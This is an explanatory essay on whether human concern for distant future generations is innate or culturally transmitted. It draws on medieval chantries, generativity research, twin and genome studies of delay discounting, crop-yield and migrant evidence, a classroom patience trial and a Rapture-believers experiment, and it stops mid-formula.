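# Cultural transmission as the source of human concern for the far future

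## What would it mean for concern about the far future to come from culture?

People sometimes act for the sake of others who will live long after them. They plant oaks, put land in trust, write constitutions and argue about where to bury nuclear waste. Psychologists, economists, historians and philosophers disagree about where this concern comes from. Some attribute it to human nature, such as parents' attachment to their children or the fear of death. Others attribute it to religions, family customs, laws and moral teaching, which each generation learns from the one before it. Some also doubt that people have much of this concern at all, since many things last for centuries without anyone having cared about the far future. The dispute has recently become relevant to language models, which learn first from text that people wrote and may pick up its attitudes to the future.

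A case from fifteenth-century Bristol shows why it is hard to infer the source of people's concern for the far future from what they do about it. In the 1440s Thomas and Joan Halleway founded a perpetual chantry in the parish church of All Saints', setting property aside so that its rents would pay a priest to say Mass for their souls for ever. Thomas died in December 1454. *‘For all future time’* (Burgess, 2018) describes the chantry's accounts, which run with only a few gaps from 1463–64 to 1540, so the parish was still maintaining the chantry more than eighty years after his death. *Trading with the Dead* (Leeson, 2021) notes that contracts of this kind often bound whoever took the land for "as long as the world standeth".

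Leeson argues that donors were motivated by belief in purgatory. Late medieval Catholics expected that nearly everyone who escaped hell would first undergo a long and painful cleansing, and the Church taught that Masses offered by the living could shorten it. On that account, the Halleways' plans included the Bristol parishioners of 1540 as suppliers, and would have worked just as well for donors who did not care whether those parishioners were happy. But donors could have wider motives. The On-line Reference Book for Medieval Studies' *Foundation of the Amyas chantry* translates a Nottingham deed of 1339, in which William de Amyas granted a chaplain a yearly rent to pray for Amyas's own soul and those of his wife, son, parents, children and ancestors, and then for all the faithful dead. The list is mostly family, but its last item, taken literally, grows every year, and by 1500 it included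 people whose grandparents Amyas never met.

### Concern, patience and reach

The Halleways' gift combines three things that can occur separately. Far-future concern is caring, for its own sake, about what happens to people or things after everyone a person will ever know has died. Patience is willingness to wait for a larger reward for oneself, and experimenters usually measure it over days to years. Far-reaching behaviour is action whose effects last for generations, whatever its motive.

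Each of the three can occur without the others. A man who saves for thirty years for his own retirement, and has no view about anything after his death, has only patience. A woman who cannot keep money until Friday may worry about the people who will live on a drowned coast in 2400. She has far-future concern, but so far neither of the others. A herder who is thinking only about milk has a long reach if his goats strip a hillside and change the valley for five hundred years. The Halleways' act plainly had a long reach too, and if relief after death counts as a reward, they also had something like patience. Their gift is not evidence either way about whether they had far-future concern.

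An innate motive is one that develops reliably without anyone teaching it, as attachment to one's children does. But acting for the far future depends on the capacity to imagine it, a motive to act, and how far ahead that motive extends, and these need not all have the same origin.

Some of the capacity to think about the future is surely part of ordinary human psychology, since anyone who stores food is imagining next winter. Yet Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, points out that most societies probably counted one, two, three and then "many", and that people now inherit a ready-made system of numerals with no upper limit. Without such a system, it is hard to see how anyone could think about the year 2500 in particular. Researchers even dispute whether the abilities that make cultural learning possible, such as imitation, evolved genetically or are themselves learned,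 a question Mesoudi (2024) lists as open in *Cultural Evolution*.

How far into the future people's concern extends is a separate question. Leeson supposes that a dead man could count on his relatives' affection for one generation, maybe two, and could expect nothing from a great-great-great-grandson. Affection in the other direction, for descendants one will never meet, may well fade at a similar rate if nothing reinforces it. Much of the disagreement between the rival accounts is about whether teaching can slow this fading.

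### How people come to share a concern

Cultural transmission is the passing on of beliefs, values and practices through teaching, imitation and shared rules rather than genes. Mesoudi distinguishes three pathways: vertical transmission from parents to children, oblique transmission from other members of the older generation, and horizontal transmission between peers. The pathway affects how long a belief is likely to last, because ideas that spread among peers change faster than ideas that parents hand down. Beliefs transmitted obliquely can be lasting or short-lived. When a whole like-minded community teaches its young, their beliefs tend to be uniform and durable. A child in a parish like All Saints', for example, heard about purgatory from nearly everyone. A single teacher or celebrity with many followers can also shift a generation's views, but that influence can end when another celebrity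 becomes popular.

Whom people learn from depends partly on local custom. In southern Ethiopia, researchers watched children for two hours at a time and recorded whom they learned from. The Nyangatom are pastoralists with a strong hierarchy of age, while the Koygu are more egalitarian hunter-gatherers. Nyangatom children learned more from parents and other adults than Koygu children did, according to *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*.

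In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) examine how much parents pass on to their children. They start from a 1982 study of American undergraduates, in which students' answers correlated with their parents' at 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics, while correlations between friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. Their own survey covered 1,905 students at an Australian university and 4,000 of the students' parents, grandparents and friends. Resemblance was strongest for religiosity, political orientation, environmentalism and health habits, and weaker for music, reading and media use. Grandparents also had some influence, mostly through the parents.

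This is mildly encouraging for a cultural account, because people most often talk about posterity when discussing religion, politics and the environment. But Tamariz and colleagues warn that resemblance does not prove transmission, because parents and children share genes and surroundings, and friends choose each other partly for being alike. Environmentalism also need not involve concern for the far future, since someone can pick up litter just to keep the beach clean this summer.

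The pathways rest on general habits of learning. Kashima (2014), in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, separates habits that depend on the content of an idea from those that depend on who holds it or how many people do. With the first kind, a learner may try a way of making arrows, find that it helps in hunting, and keep it. Such trials can't teach anyone to act for the far future, because the learner dies before the results are known. So if such conduct spreads by learning, it must spread mostly because of who already practices it or how many people do.

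People tend to copy those with prestige. Henrich argues that a newcomer who cannot tell who is skilled can still see whom everyone else watches and defers to, and can copy that person. People also tend to conform, adopting whatever most of the group does. And they check whether the person they might copy means what he says, usually by looking for a sacrifice. Founding a chantry was expensive, so a prominent parishioner who founded one gave evidence of his sincerity and may have led other prosperous parishioners to do the same.

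On Henrich's account, a norm exists once people learn both a behaviour and a standard for judging those who fail to follow it. People then internalise the standard, so they come to want to do what they first did to avoid disapproval. Henrich attributes an important part of human altruism towards strangers, such as charitable giving, to this process. Internalisation matters most for the present question because it would allow culture to produce a real motive and not merely compliance. However, Henrich has living strangers in mind, and extending his account to people three centuries from now requires a further argument.

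There are two reasons to be cautious about that argument. First, the reputations and punishments that uphold generous norms have also upheld footbinding, so the existence of internalised norms gives no reason to expect norms about the unborn in particular. Second, people can pass on a practice without passing on the reason for it. Traditional cooks in the Americas added wood ash to corn meal, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. Henrich reports that when interviewers asked why, the cooks said it was their custom. Similarly, a rule against felling a certain wood could protect people for ten generations even if nobody who followed it thought about those people. Culture would then have transmitted behaviour that helps people in the far future without transmitting concern for them.

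### Four positions

On the innate view, people care about posterity in much the way they care about their children, perhaps because the same attachment extends to later generations. Teaching gives them words for this concern and occasions to express it. Defenders of the innate view can point to how readily people everywhere talk about the world their grandchildren will live in. They have to explain why some people's concern reaches further into the future than others', if it does.

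On the transmitted view, people without instruction would care only about those they know and others a little beyond that circle. They would learn concern for the distant unborn through the norms and models just described, which makes it more like a taste for a particular liturgy than like an innate drive such as hunger.

On the mixed account, culture takes innate short-range motives, such as love of kin or fear of death, and directs them at the far future. This may be only a compromise that nobody could object to, so it matters whether the account predicts anything that the other accounts don't.

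The sceptic doubts that there is much concern for the far future to explain, innate or otherwise, despite the many lasting institutions and all the high-minded talk. Leeson's chantry founders fit this view well, since they evidently thought that later generations would need to be paid.

| Position | Across societies | Between people in one society | When the teaching lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate | Concern reaches about equally far everywhere, even where nobody preaches about posterity | Differences are small, or follow genes more than upbringing | Concern carries on |
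| Transmitted | Reach varies widely and follows local teaching | Differences follow whoever did the teaching | Concern fades within a generation or two |
| Mixed | The distant objects vary, and the same few near motives lie behind them | Strength follows temperament; choice of object follows upbringing | The near motive finds another object |
| Sceptical | Hardly anyone gives up much for distant strangers, whatever they profess | Professed concern predicts little about costly choices | Behaviour continues while someone living profits from it |

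The transmitted and mixed accounts are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both predict that societies will differ. The last column is the best place to look for a difference. If people who lose a doctrine about posterity turn to their own affairs, that favours the transmitted account, whereas if they start endowing libraries named after themselves, that favours the mixed account.

### Generativity: a mixed account in detail

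The most developed mixed account comes from the psychology of adulthood. In 1950 the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson introduced the word "generativity" for "the concern in establishing and guiding the next generation", which he considered the main task of middle age. He called it a drive and thought it could be directed at works and ideas as well as children. In 1992 the psychologists Dan McAdams and Ed de St. Aubin proposed a seven-part theory of generativity. *A validation of a measure of generativity and an empirical exploration* (de St. Aubin, 1993) explains how the parts fit together.

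Two of the parts, inner desire and cultural demand, are sources of motivation. Inner desire consists of a need to be needed and a wish not to die, or at least to achieve "symbolic immortality" through something that remains. Cultural demand is the pressure adults feel from society to take responsibility for younger people, or to maintain values and traditions for others to inherit. Together they produce a conscious concern for the next generation. Whether concern becomes commitment, meaning goals and plans, depends partly on what Erikson called "belief in the species", a conviction that the human enterprise is worth continuing. Commitment leads to action, which may mean creating something, maintaining it or offering it to others. Finally, people include these efforts in a narration, the story they tell about their lives and what will be left of them.

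So desire motivates people's concern and cultural demand gives it much of its direction, but nothing in the theory determines how far into the future it reaches. A grandchild can satisfy the need to be needed. The wish for symbolic immortality has no natural stopping point, but it is a wish to outlast oneself, which is different from wishing later people well. John Kotre, another psychologist whose work de St. Aubin discusses, made the related point in 1984 that the impulse to outlive the self can lead to vice as easily as virtue. One of his examples is a cult leader who draws his followers' veneration to himself. Cultural demand could in principle extend concern any distance into the future, but it could equally require only that adults raise their children, and either would be consistent with the theory.

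The standard questionnaire, the Loyola Generativity Scale, has the same gap. It asks people how often each of 20 statements applies to them. Most concern teaching, giving advice, volunteering, being productive or improving the neighbourhood. Only three refer to the time after the respondent's death, and they are all about the respondent, covering whether others will remember them, whether anything they have done will survive, and whether their contributions will still exist. A person could therefore get the top score without far-future concern in the sense defined here. In *Who Believes in the Species?*, Wang, Zakharin and Bates (2022) analysed answers from 1,570 Australians and then from 311 people in Britain, and found that the scale measures three related things, which are aiding the next generation, maintaining the world, and leaving a legacy. This separation between the wish for a legacy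 and the wish to help is what we would expect if the theory's "inner desire" contains different motives. All three were partly heritable in twins, but the study could not compare cultures, so it could not show what cultural demand adds.

Generativity theory is a good model of how an innate drive and a social expectation might combine, but it is weak evidence that the two together produce concern for people centuries away.

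### How an act reaches the far future

An act can affect distant generations because the person doing it cares about them, as when a donor gives because the lives of people in 2400 matter to her. A near motive combined with a belief can have the same effect. A donor may want relief from purgatory, a lasting name, or a dead father's approval, and believe that a permanent gift will secure it. An institution can also continue the act after the founder and his motive are gone, because trustees draw salaries and rivals stand to gain if the trustees fail in their duties.

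A single gift may involve more than one of these. If Leeson is right, the Halleways acted from a near motive and a belief, but neither explains why a priest was still at the altar in 1540. To keep priests serving, founders relied on contracts that gave living people an incentive to watch the priest and the landholder.

Each route calls for different evidence. One can detect a near motive joined to a belief by looking at cases where the belief collapses but the needs of distant people stay the same. A donor who cared about those people would look for another way to help them, whereas a donor who cared about purgatory would stop or spend the money on some other protection for the soul. One can detect a motive about distant people by looking at choices where the near reward and the distant benefit conflict, such as the choice between a gift that carries the donor's name but does little and an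 anonymous gift that does more. Another test is whether donors change their plans on learning that the gift will be useless in two hundred years, since this will matter much more to a person who wants to help than to one who wants to be seen giving.

For institutions, the most informative moment is when the money runs out. If the custodians leave when their pay stops, incentives were sustaining the practice; if they continue unpaid, someone has passed on a motive along with the rules. But belief and funding often end together. A government that condemns a doctrine is likely to seize the property attached to it, and then nobody can tell whether the prayers stopped because people lost their faith or because they lost the rental income. The most useful cases are those in which the belief ended but the endowment remained, or the reverse.

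## Is patience inherited through genes or taught?

Patience is the part of this dispute that researchers can measure most easily. They offer people a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and work out from the answers how quickly a reward loses value as the wait for it grows. Psychologists call this loss delay discounting. Someone can be patient and care nothing for posterity, but the innate and transmitted views each explain both traits in a similar way, and for patience there is evidence from twins, genomes, migrants and schoolchildren. If teaching can extend people's concern to three centuries ahead, it can probably also get them to wait two weeks for a larger reward.

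The usual model of discounting is a hyperbolic curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how steeply that person discounts, so impatient people have a high k. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 due in 100 days is worth $50 today. If k is 0.001, it is worth about $91.

### What the genetic studies measure

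Twin studies have put the heritability of delay discounting at 35 to 62%, according to the summary in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025). Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers can estimate it from twins because identical twins have the same genes, fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose genes account for a share G of the variation and the shared home for a share H. Identical twins should then correlate at G + H and fraternal twins at G/2 + H, so G is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlated at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, genes would account for 40% of the variation and the home for 10%.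 The remaining half would come from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

The method assumes that families and friends do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in any way that affects the twins' patience. If they do, the estimate is too high.

Genome-wide studies look for genetic influences in people's DNA directly, without comparing twins. Thorpe and colleagues studied 134,935 American customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, all of mostly European ancestry, who had answered 27 questions about smaller sums now and larger sums later. The researchers calculated each person's k from the answers, then tested some 14 million points at which people's DNA commonly differs for links to k. Eleven regions of the genome passed the strict threshold that such studies use, each with a very small effect. All common variants together accounted for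 9.85% of the variation in k. An earlier study of 23,217 people, by much the same team, had put this share at 12.2%, but the association it reported on the X chromosome did not reappear in the larger sample. *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share at 20% in children aged nine and ten. With only 5,548 children, the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 40%.

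Twin and genome-wide estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Twin studies capture inherited differences of every kind, including rare mutations that run in a single family, while genome-wide estimates cover only the additive effects of fairly common variants. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* notes that this kind of gap, which geneticists call "missing heritability", is usual for psychological traits. Rare variants may explain some of it, and twin studies that overestimate the role of genes may explain the rest. How much each contributes is unsettled for discounting, and the answer matters a good deal for interpreting the resemblance between parents and children.

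Even the lower figure does not mean that genes act on patience directly. Thorpe and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.57 between discounting and educational attainment, so the variants associated with steep discounting overlap heavily with those associated with leaving school early. A variant that kept children in school for longer would be associated with patience even if schooling alone made them more patient. The researchers tried to remove the genetic variation that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function (the ability to control one's attention and actions). None of the eleven regions then passed the strict threshold, although seven passed a looser one. Because the subtraction also greatly reduced the analysis's statistical power, this does not prove that the other four regions were linked to discounting only through schooling.

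A trait can also be innate without being heritable. Parental love could be innate, but if everybody loved their children equally, its heritability would be zero, because there would be no differences for genes to cause. Learned traits can be heritable too. Knowledge of Latin may be somewhat heritable in a country where clever children take Latin, even though nobody learns it without a teacher. So the twin studies support only one of the innate view's predictions, that differences between people in one society should be partly genetic.

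Heritability estimates don't explain why one society is more patient than another. Two towns could have the same mix of genes, but only one might run a savings bank in every primary school. Genes could account for half of the differences in patience within each town even if the banks caused all of the difference between the towns. The genome-wide data are also limited because all the participants had at least 97% European ancestry. Thorpe and colleagues used their results to build a polygenic score, a sum of a person's variants weighted by their estimated effects. The score was associated with 212 medical conditions among 66,917 hospital patients of European ancestry, but with none among up to 12,383 patients of African ancestry. The researchers attributed this to the smaller sample and to the poor performance of such scores in populations genetically distant from the one used to build them.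 Using the score to compare the patience of nations would mostly measure this difference in performance.

### Parents and their grown children

If parents teach patience, patient parents should tend to have patient children. *Intergenerational transfer of time and risk preferences* (Brown and van der Pol, 2015) reviews several studies that tested this. In a Dutch household survey, the future orientation of 308 people aged 16 to 21 correlated at 0.28 with their fathers' and 0.31 with their mothers'. An American study that inferred patience from how much families saved found correlations of 0.11 to 0.22. In French data, the correlation was about 0.25, but the association weakened after the researchers adjusted for other family characteristics.

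Genes alone could produce correlations like these, so they aren't clear evidence of upbringing. A child gets half of each parent's genes, so if genetic effects simply add up and parents pass on nothing else, the correlation between parent and child should be half the heritability. For the twin estimates of 35 to 62%, that is about 0.18 to 0.31, a range that includes most of the correlations researchers have found. But if the true heritability is nearer the 10% from the genome-wide study, genes alone would give only about 0.05, and most of the resemblance would need another explanation. The parent-child studies can't show which is right, and Brown and van der Pol acknowledge that both inheritance and learning may contribute.

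Brown and van der Pol used an annual survey of the same Australian households, in which people reported which period mattered most to them in planning their saving and spending, from the next week to more than ten years ahead. They matched young people aged 16 to 25 with their parents and found that the resemblance was strongest for the longest planning horizons. This fits the idea that families hand down long views in particular. However, 95% of these young people still lived with a parent, so they would have shared the household's money worries as well as its ways of thinking. The answers were also unstable. Of the young men who gave a horizon of ten years or more, a quarter had said a week or a few months the year before.

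The American students of 1982 resembled their parents much more closely in religion than in patience. Some of the difference must arise because patience was measured roughly, since people know which church they belong to but are vague about how far ahead they plan. But it may also arise because parents teach religion deliberately, while few seem to give their children regular lessons in how to weigh the future against the present.

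### Crops and long-term orientation

Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, propose that societies differ in patience because their ancestors could get different returns from planting crops.

Their argument starts from a choice facing a farmer with two working periods in his life. He can hunt, gather and herd, which yields R₀ in each period, or he can plant, which leaves him with only 1 unit in the first period but yields R₁ in the second. Let β be the weight he gives to the second period, somewhere between 0 and 1. Planting is worth it for him if β is above a threshold:

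β̂ = ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀)

If R₀ is 2 and R₁ is 8, the threshold is one half. If better crops raise R₁ to 16, the threshold falls to a third, and less patient people start to plant as well. Planters have more food and so raise more children, to whom they pass on their patience. Experiencing a good harvest also makes planters more patient, so they pass on more patience than they inherited. Over the generations, populations therefore become more patient where the return to planting is higher. The model works equally well whether parents pass on patience through their genes, by example, or both, which Galor and Özak acknowledge by attributing the result to "selection, adaptation and learning processes".

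To test this, they needed to measure how much the land could yield. They used estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of how much of each crop the climate would allow in each small cell of a world grid, assuming rain-fed farming with few inputs, as in early agriculture. They did not use actual harvests because patient farmers may get more out of the same field. They converted tonnes into calories and gave each cell the yield of its best available crop. For the crops known before 1500, national averages range from 0.5 to 18 million kilocalories per hectare per year, with a mean of 7.2.

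Galor and Özak's main measure of patience is Geert Hofstede's index of Long-Term Orientation, which scores countries from 0 to 100. In a comparison of 87 countries with others on the same continent, a crop yield one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) was associated with a score 7.4 points higher. When Galor and Özak instead used yields from the places each country's people descended from, and adjusted for geography and for how long those ancestors had farmed, the difference rose to 13.3 points, or about half a standard deviation of the index. When they included both yields in the analysis, only the ancestral one predicted the score. This suggests that people carried the trait with them when they moved, since otherwise Australians should be about as patient as other people living on similar land.

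The Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Old World and the Americas after 1492, gave Galor and Özak something close to an experiment. A new crop raised a region's potential yield only if it beat the best crop already there. Two regions with the same best yield in 1450 could end up with different yields once maize or potatoes arrived, for reasons unrelated to the character of their people. Galor and Özak found that a one-standard-deviation larger gain in yield was associated with 9.9 more points on the index, and a one-standard-deviation higher yield before the Exchange with another 10.6. Both yields were again based on where people's ancestors came from.

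Galor and Özak tested whether crop yield and long-term orientation were associated because patient people had moved to better land. They looked only at the Old World, where migration after 1500 replaced fewer populations, and then at countries where at least 90% of people descend from those who lived there in 1500. If migration were producing the association, it should have been weaker in these countries, but it was at least as strong. Crop yield also didn't predict the other national traits that Hofstede measured, such as individualism or acceptance of hierarchy, so the index of long-term orientation was not just reflecting some general difference between farming countries.

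They then studied the children of migrants. The European Social Survey asked people whether they generally planned for the future or took each day as it came. The study used answers from 2,584 people who were born in the country where they were interviewed but had at least one parent born abroad, and compared only people living in the same country. When pre-1500 yield in the parent's country of origin was one standard deviation higher, people scored 2 to 3 points higher on a 100-point scale of planning for the future. The difference was 5 to 6 points when both parents came from the same foreign country. In American data, the children of migrants from high-yield countries were also less likely to smoke.

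These effects are smaller than the national ones. The gain in yield after 1500, the main natural experiment, had no statistically significant effect on how these migrants' children answered the question about planning. It did predict whether they had saved for old age, with a difference of 2 to 10 percentage points depending on the comparison.

### Does the harvest show culture at work?

Galor and Özak call the effect "culturally embodied" because it persists when people move to another country. But migrants take their genes with them too. Comparing the children of migrants living in one country can show that the effect comes from ancestry rather than the land or laws around them, but not whether their ancestors passed it on through teaching or genes.

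The stronger argument for culture is that some 18 to 25 generations passed between 1500 and the decline of farming. That is ample time for customs to change, and immigrants' values have often shifted within a few generations. Galor and Özak consider it a short period for genetic change, though they call such change "not implausible". For the period before 1500, they leave both cultural and genetic evolution open. The case for culture therefore relies on the effect of the newer crops, which did not appear in the migrants' answers about planning. The results on saving fit the cultural explanation better. I conclude only that the crop evidence makes a cultural contribution likely, without measuring its size.

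Studies that link a modern outcome to conditions centuries ago have also drawn a more general criticism. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in climate, wealth, religion and much else, so 87 countries are not 87 independent tests. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly replaced the historical variables in several well-known studies with artificial noise, generated so that nearby places had similar values, as they do in real data. The noise often explained the modern outcome as well as the historical variables had.

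Galor and Özak adjusted their margins of error for clustering of this kind, and their results held. They also calculated that a factor they had missed could account for the effect only if it were three to six times as closely related to the gain in yield as everything they had controlled for. Their evidence from within countries is weaker. They used answers from nearly 218,000 people in the World Values Survey and counted people as long-term oriented if they chose thrift as an especially important quality for children to learn. Across countries, crop yield predicted this answer. When they compared individuals within the same country, the effect shrank to about a tenth of its size. Between regions of the same country, it fell by more than half but remained statistically significant. Galor and Özak attribute this to migration within countries, which weakens the link between where people live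 and where their ancestors farmed. That may be right, but the effect would also shrink if some other difference between countries had produced the association.

The evidence also has a gap of several centuries, because there are no surveys of peasants from, say, 1700. Galor and Özak point out that Emilia-Romagna, which has the highest potential yield of any Italian region, makes a vinegar that takes 12 to 25 years to mature. But one could find an example like this for almost any hypothesis.

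### Migrant pupils in Florida

School records offer closer evidence of how families might pass on long-term thinking. In *Long-Term Orientation and Educational Performance*, Figlio, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) used a decade of records on migrants' children in Florida's public schools, along with birth certificates for those born in the state. They gave each child born abroad the Hofstede long-term orientation score of the country of birth, and each child born in the United States a score based on the language spoken at home. They then compared children who attended the same school in the same year.

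A score one standard deviation higher was associated with third-grade results that were 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.07 higher in reading. The advantage grew between third and eighth grade. Children from high-scoring backgrounds also got into less trouble and were 1.9 percentage points more likely to finish high school in four years. Among children born in the United States, the score's association with mathematics results was nearly as strong as that of having a mother with a four-year degree.

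However, nobody measured the patience of these children. The score describes a country or a language, and the outcomes are school results, which depend on many things besides the ability to wait. The index is also an odd mixture of survey answers about thrift, national pride and service to others. Figlio and colleagues got similar results using thrift alone, which helps, but valuing thrift as something to teach children is still not a close measure of a child's own k.

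The Florida data also provide evidence about how patience is passed on. Parents from high-scoring countries chose better schools within their district. Among children who had done exceptionally well in the third-grade tests but were not yet in a gifted programme, Figlio and colleagues found that those from high-scoring backgrounds were more likely to be in one a year later, most likely because their parents pushed for a place, which is usually needed to get in. The association between the score and school results was also stronger where more pupils spoke the child's home language, as one would expect if children pick up values more readily when the people around them share those values.

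The finding about classmates is the hardest to explain by genes, because having Vietnamese-speaking classmates doesn't change a child's DNA. But families who settle near others from their country may differ from those who don't. In another test, Figlio and colleagues compared children who were born in the same foreign country but spoke different languages. Those whose language does not require speakers to mark the future grammatically did better at school, in line with a theory that such languages make the future feel nearer. Comparing children from the same country removes differences between countries, but not between groups within a country, which often differ in ancestry as well as language. Like the crop studies, the Florida study makes culture the more plausible explanation for some of the pattern but can't rule out genes.

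### Teaching patience in Istanbul

A randomised experiment can rule out a genetic explanation, because which schools are chosen to teach a lesson doesn't depend on anyone's genes. Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, ran one in state primary schools in Istanbul. They asked third-grade teachers whether they wanted to take part in a programme on saving and economic decisions, and about 60% agreed. They then randomly assigned the willing teachers' schools to three groups. Fifteen schools taught the material in spring 2013, ten taught it that autumn, and twelve served as controls whose pupils never received it.

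The course took at least two hours a week for up to eight weeks. In one story, a girl named Zeynep wants a bicycle but keeps finding other things to spend her money on. She uses a time machine to visit one future in which she saved and another in which she didn't. The pupils discussed how she would feel in each, then built their own time machines. Alan and Ertac took care that teachers did not simply tell children to wait. In another story, about twin sisters with different tastes, one sister chooses to get something worse sooner and doesn't regret it.

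The researchers tested the pupils' patience in class, using toys and stationery as gifts. In the first test, each child chose between two gifts that day and a larger number in a week, which rose from two to ten. Pupils who had taken the course needed 0.82 fewer gifts to be willing to wait, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In later tests, the children divided five tokens between an "earlier" bowl and a "later" bowl, and tokens in the later bowl earned interest. At the lower interest rate, the control group put about 2.0 tokens in the bowl for that day, and pupils who had taken the course put in 0.46 fewer, or 0.27 standard deviations. The effect was the same in the autumn schools as in the spring schools.

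The children might have learnt what the visitors wanted to see, so in a third round, up to a year after the course, Alan and Ertac had them choose anonymously. The difference was no smaller. School records, which did not depend on choices about toys, showed that a year after the first courses ended, pupils who had taken part were about 10 percentage points less likely to receive a low grade for behaviour.

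In March 2016 Alan and Ertac traced 63% of the children to their middle schools, almost three years after the first group had finished the course. The effect persisted, mainly among girls, stronger students and those whose choices had been consistent over time at the start. This is impressive for a course of about sixteen hours, but Alan and Ertac do not claim to have changed the children's underlying time preference. The pupils may have come to admire patience and wanted to see themselves as patient. That would still fit a cultural account, since people internalise norms in much this way.

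The age of the pupils may matter, since a later meta-analysis of such teaching and a trial in Uganda together found effects in young people but not in adults. If so, people in charge of children can influence patience in a way that preachers to adults can't, and oblique transmission by teachers can work as well as vertical transmission by parents.

These findings are consistent with the twin studies. A course that made every child in a school more patient by the same amount would not change the differences between them, and so would not change the heritability. The trial does contradict the idea that a heritable trait must be fixed.

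### When waiting does not pay

A society can also be impatient because waiting is a bad choice for its members. Salali and Migliano (2015) compared foragers in the Congo Basin with townspeople and found steeper discounting among the foragers. The difference could be cultural, since the two groups bring up their children to different ways of life. But townspeople also have markets where they can sell things and keep the money, while a forager whose meat will spoil, or whose companions expect a share of it tonight, gains little by putting off a meal. Poverty could also explain the difference, because someone who is hungry today has a good reason to take the smaller portion now, whatever his upbringing.

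A comparison between groups at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Following people who move would help. If foragers become patient within months of settling in town, and impatient again when they go back, they are responding to circumstances. But families are passing something down if the foragers' grandchildren still discount steeply after two generations of wages and shops. Some evidence already suggests that circumstances matter. Alan and Ertac cite studies in which war and natural disasters changed people's time preferences, and Thorpe and colleagues warn that socio-economic status can greatly affect discounting. This also complicates the crop studies, although Galor and Özak found that their results held after they adjusted for past prosperity.

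### Whose reward?

In nearly all of this research, people were asked about waiting for rewards that they would receive themselves. The American volunteers chose between sums of money for themselves, and the migrants' children in Europe said whether they had saved for their own old age. The longest horizon the Australian households could choose was "more than ten years ahead", which for a twenty-year-old is still well before retirement. Alan and Ertac came closest to an exception in their anonymous round, where one child's choice, drawn at random, decided what the whole class received. But the child who chose still got the same toys as everyone else, and the wait was no longer than a week.

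As its title indicates, *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for* found that adolescents discounted delayed rewards differently depending on who would receive them. A person's k for his own money is therefore not a reliable guide to his k for a friend's money, and an unborn stranger is even more distant than a friend.

There is good evidence that culture can change time preference, and the Istanbul trial is the strongest part of it. This evidence doesn't show that culture creates concern for distant people. In the discounting formula, lessons in patience lower k, the rate at which a reward loses value with delay. If a person gives no weight to the welfare of someone in 2400, then A, the size of the reward, is zero, and so is V, its present value, however patient that person is.

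## Can religious belief change how far ahead people act?

A religious doctrine can give people a reason to plan for the distant future without making them kinder or more patient. If a man who mainly wants to avoid pain comes to believe that he will be reborn on earth many times, he has a selfish reason to care about the state of the rivers in 2400, because he expects to drink from them. If he expects purgatory instead, he has a selfish reason to care about what happens to his soul centuries after his death. A covenant appeals to people's concern for their family. In Genesis, God promises the land of Canaan to Abraham and his descendants for ever, so a reader who counts himself among those descendants may think that his obedience today affects what his great-great-grandchildren will receive.

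In the discounting formula, these beliefs raise A, the size of the distant reward, without changing k, the rate of discounting. They also differ in which future they lead believers to care about. A person who expects rebirth has a stake in the earth's future, while someone who expects to spend eternity in heaven can have an extremely long horizon without caring what happens to the earth.

Doctrines that lengthen people's time horizons are hard to study because the results arrive after everyone involved has died. Researchers have had more success studying a doctrine that shortened believers' time horizon to a couple of weeks.

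### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

Harold Camping, the president of the American Christian network Family Radio, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, everyone else would suffer five months of catastrophe, and on 21 October God would destroy all creation. Camping got the year by dating Noah's flood to 4990 BC and adding 7,000 years. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars spreading the message, some of it on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

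If Camping was right, money would be worthless after 21 May, both to people in heaven and those left behind. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used this to test whether his followers really believed him. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California. For comparison, on 14 May they went to a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but hold that nobody can know the date.

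Each volunteer looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The smallest amount circled was the person's cutoff. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. If the volunteer had circled the amount on it, they got a cheque for that sum, payable in four weeks. Otherwise they got a cheque for $5, payable at once. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because the cutoff did not affect the size of the later payment. Someone who would have waited for $20, but circled only amounts above $100, could have ended up with $5 if the ball drawn was marked $50. The volunteers also chose in private, so they had little reason to choose in a way that would impress fellow believers.

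The 29 Adventists behaved much like participants in laboratory studies of patience, with a median cutoff of $7 and an average of about $20. One of the 23 Family Radio members would have waited for $200, and the other 22 all had cutoffs at the top of the scale. In the hyperbolic formula, k is about 0.014 per day for the typical Adventist and about 3.5 for the typical Family Radio member, or roughly 250 times as large.

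It would be silly to call this impatience. Augenblick and colleagues instead wrote the choice as

5 = δ × p × v

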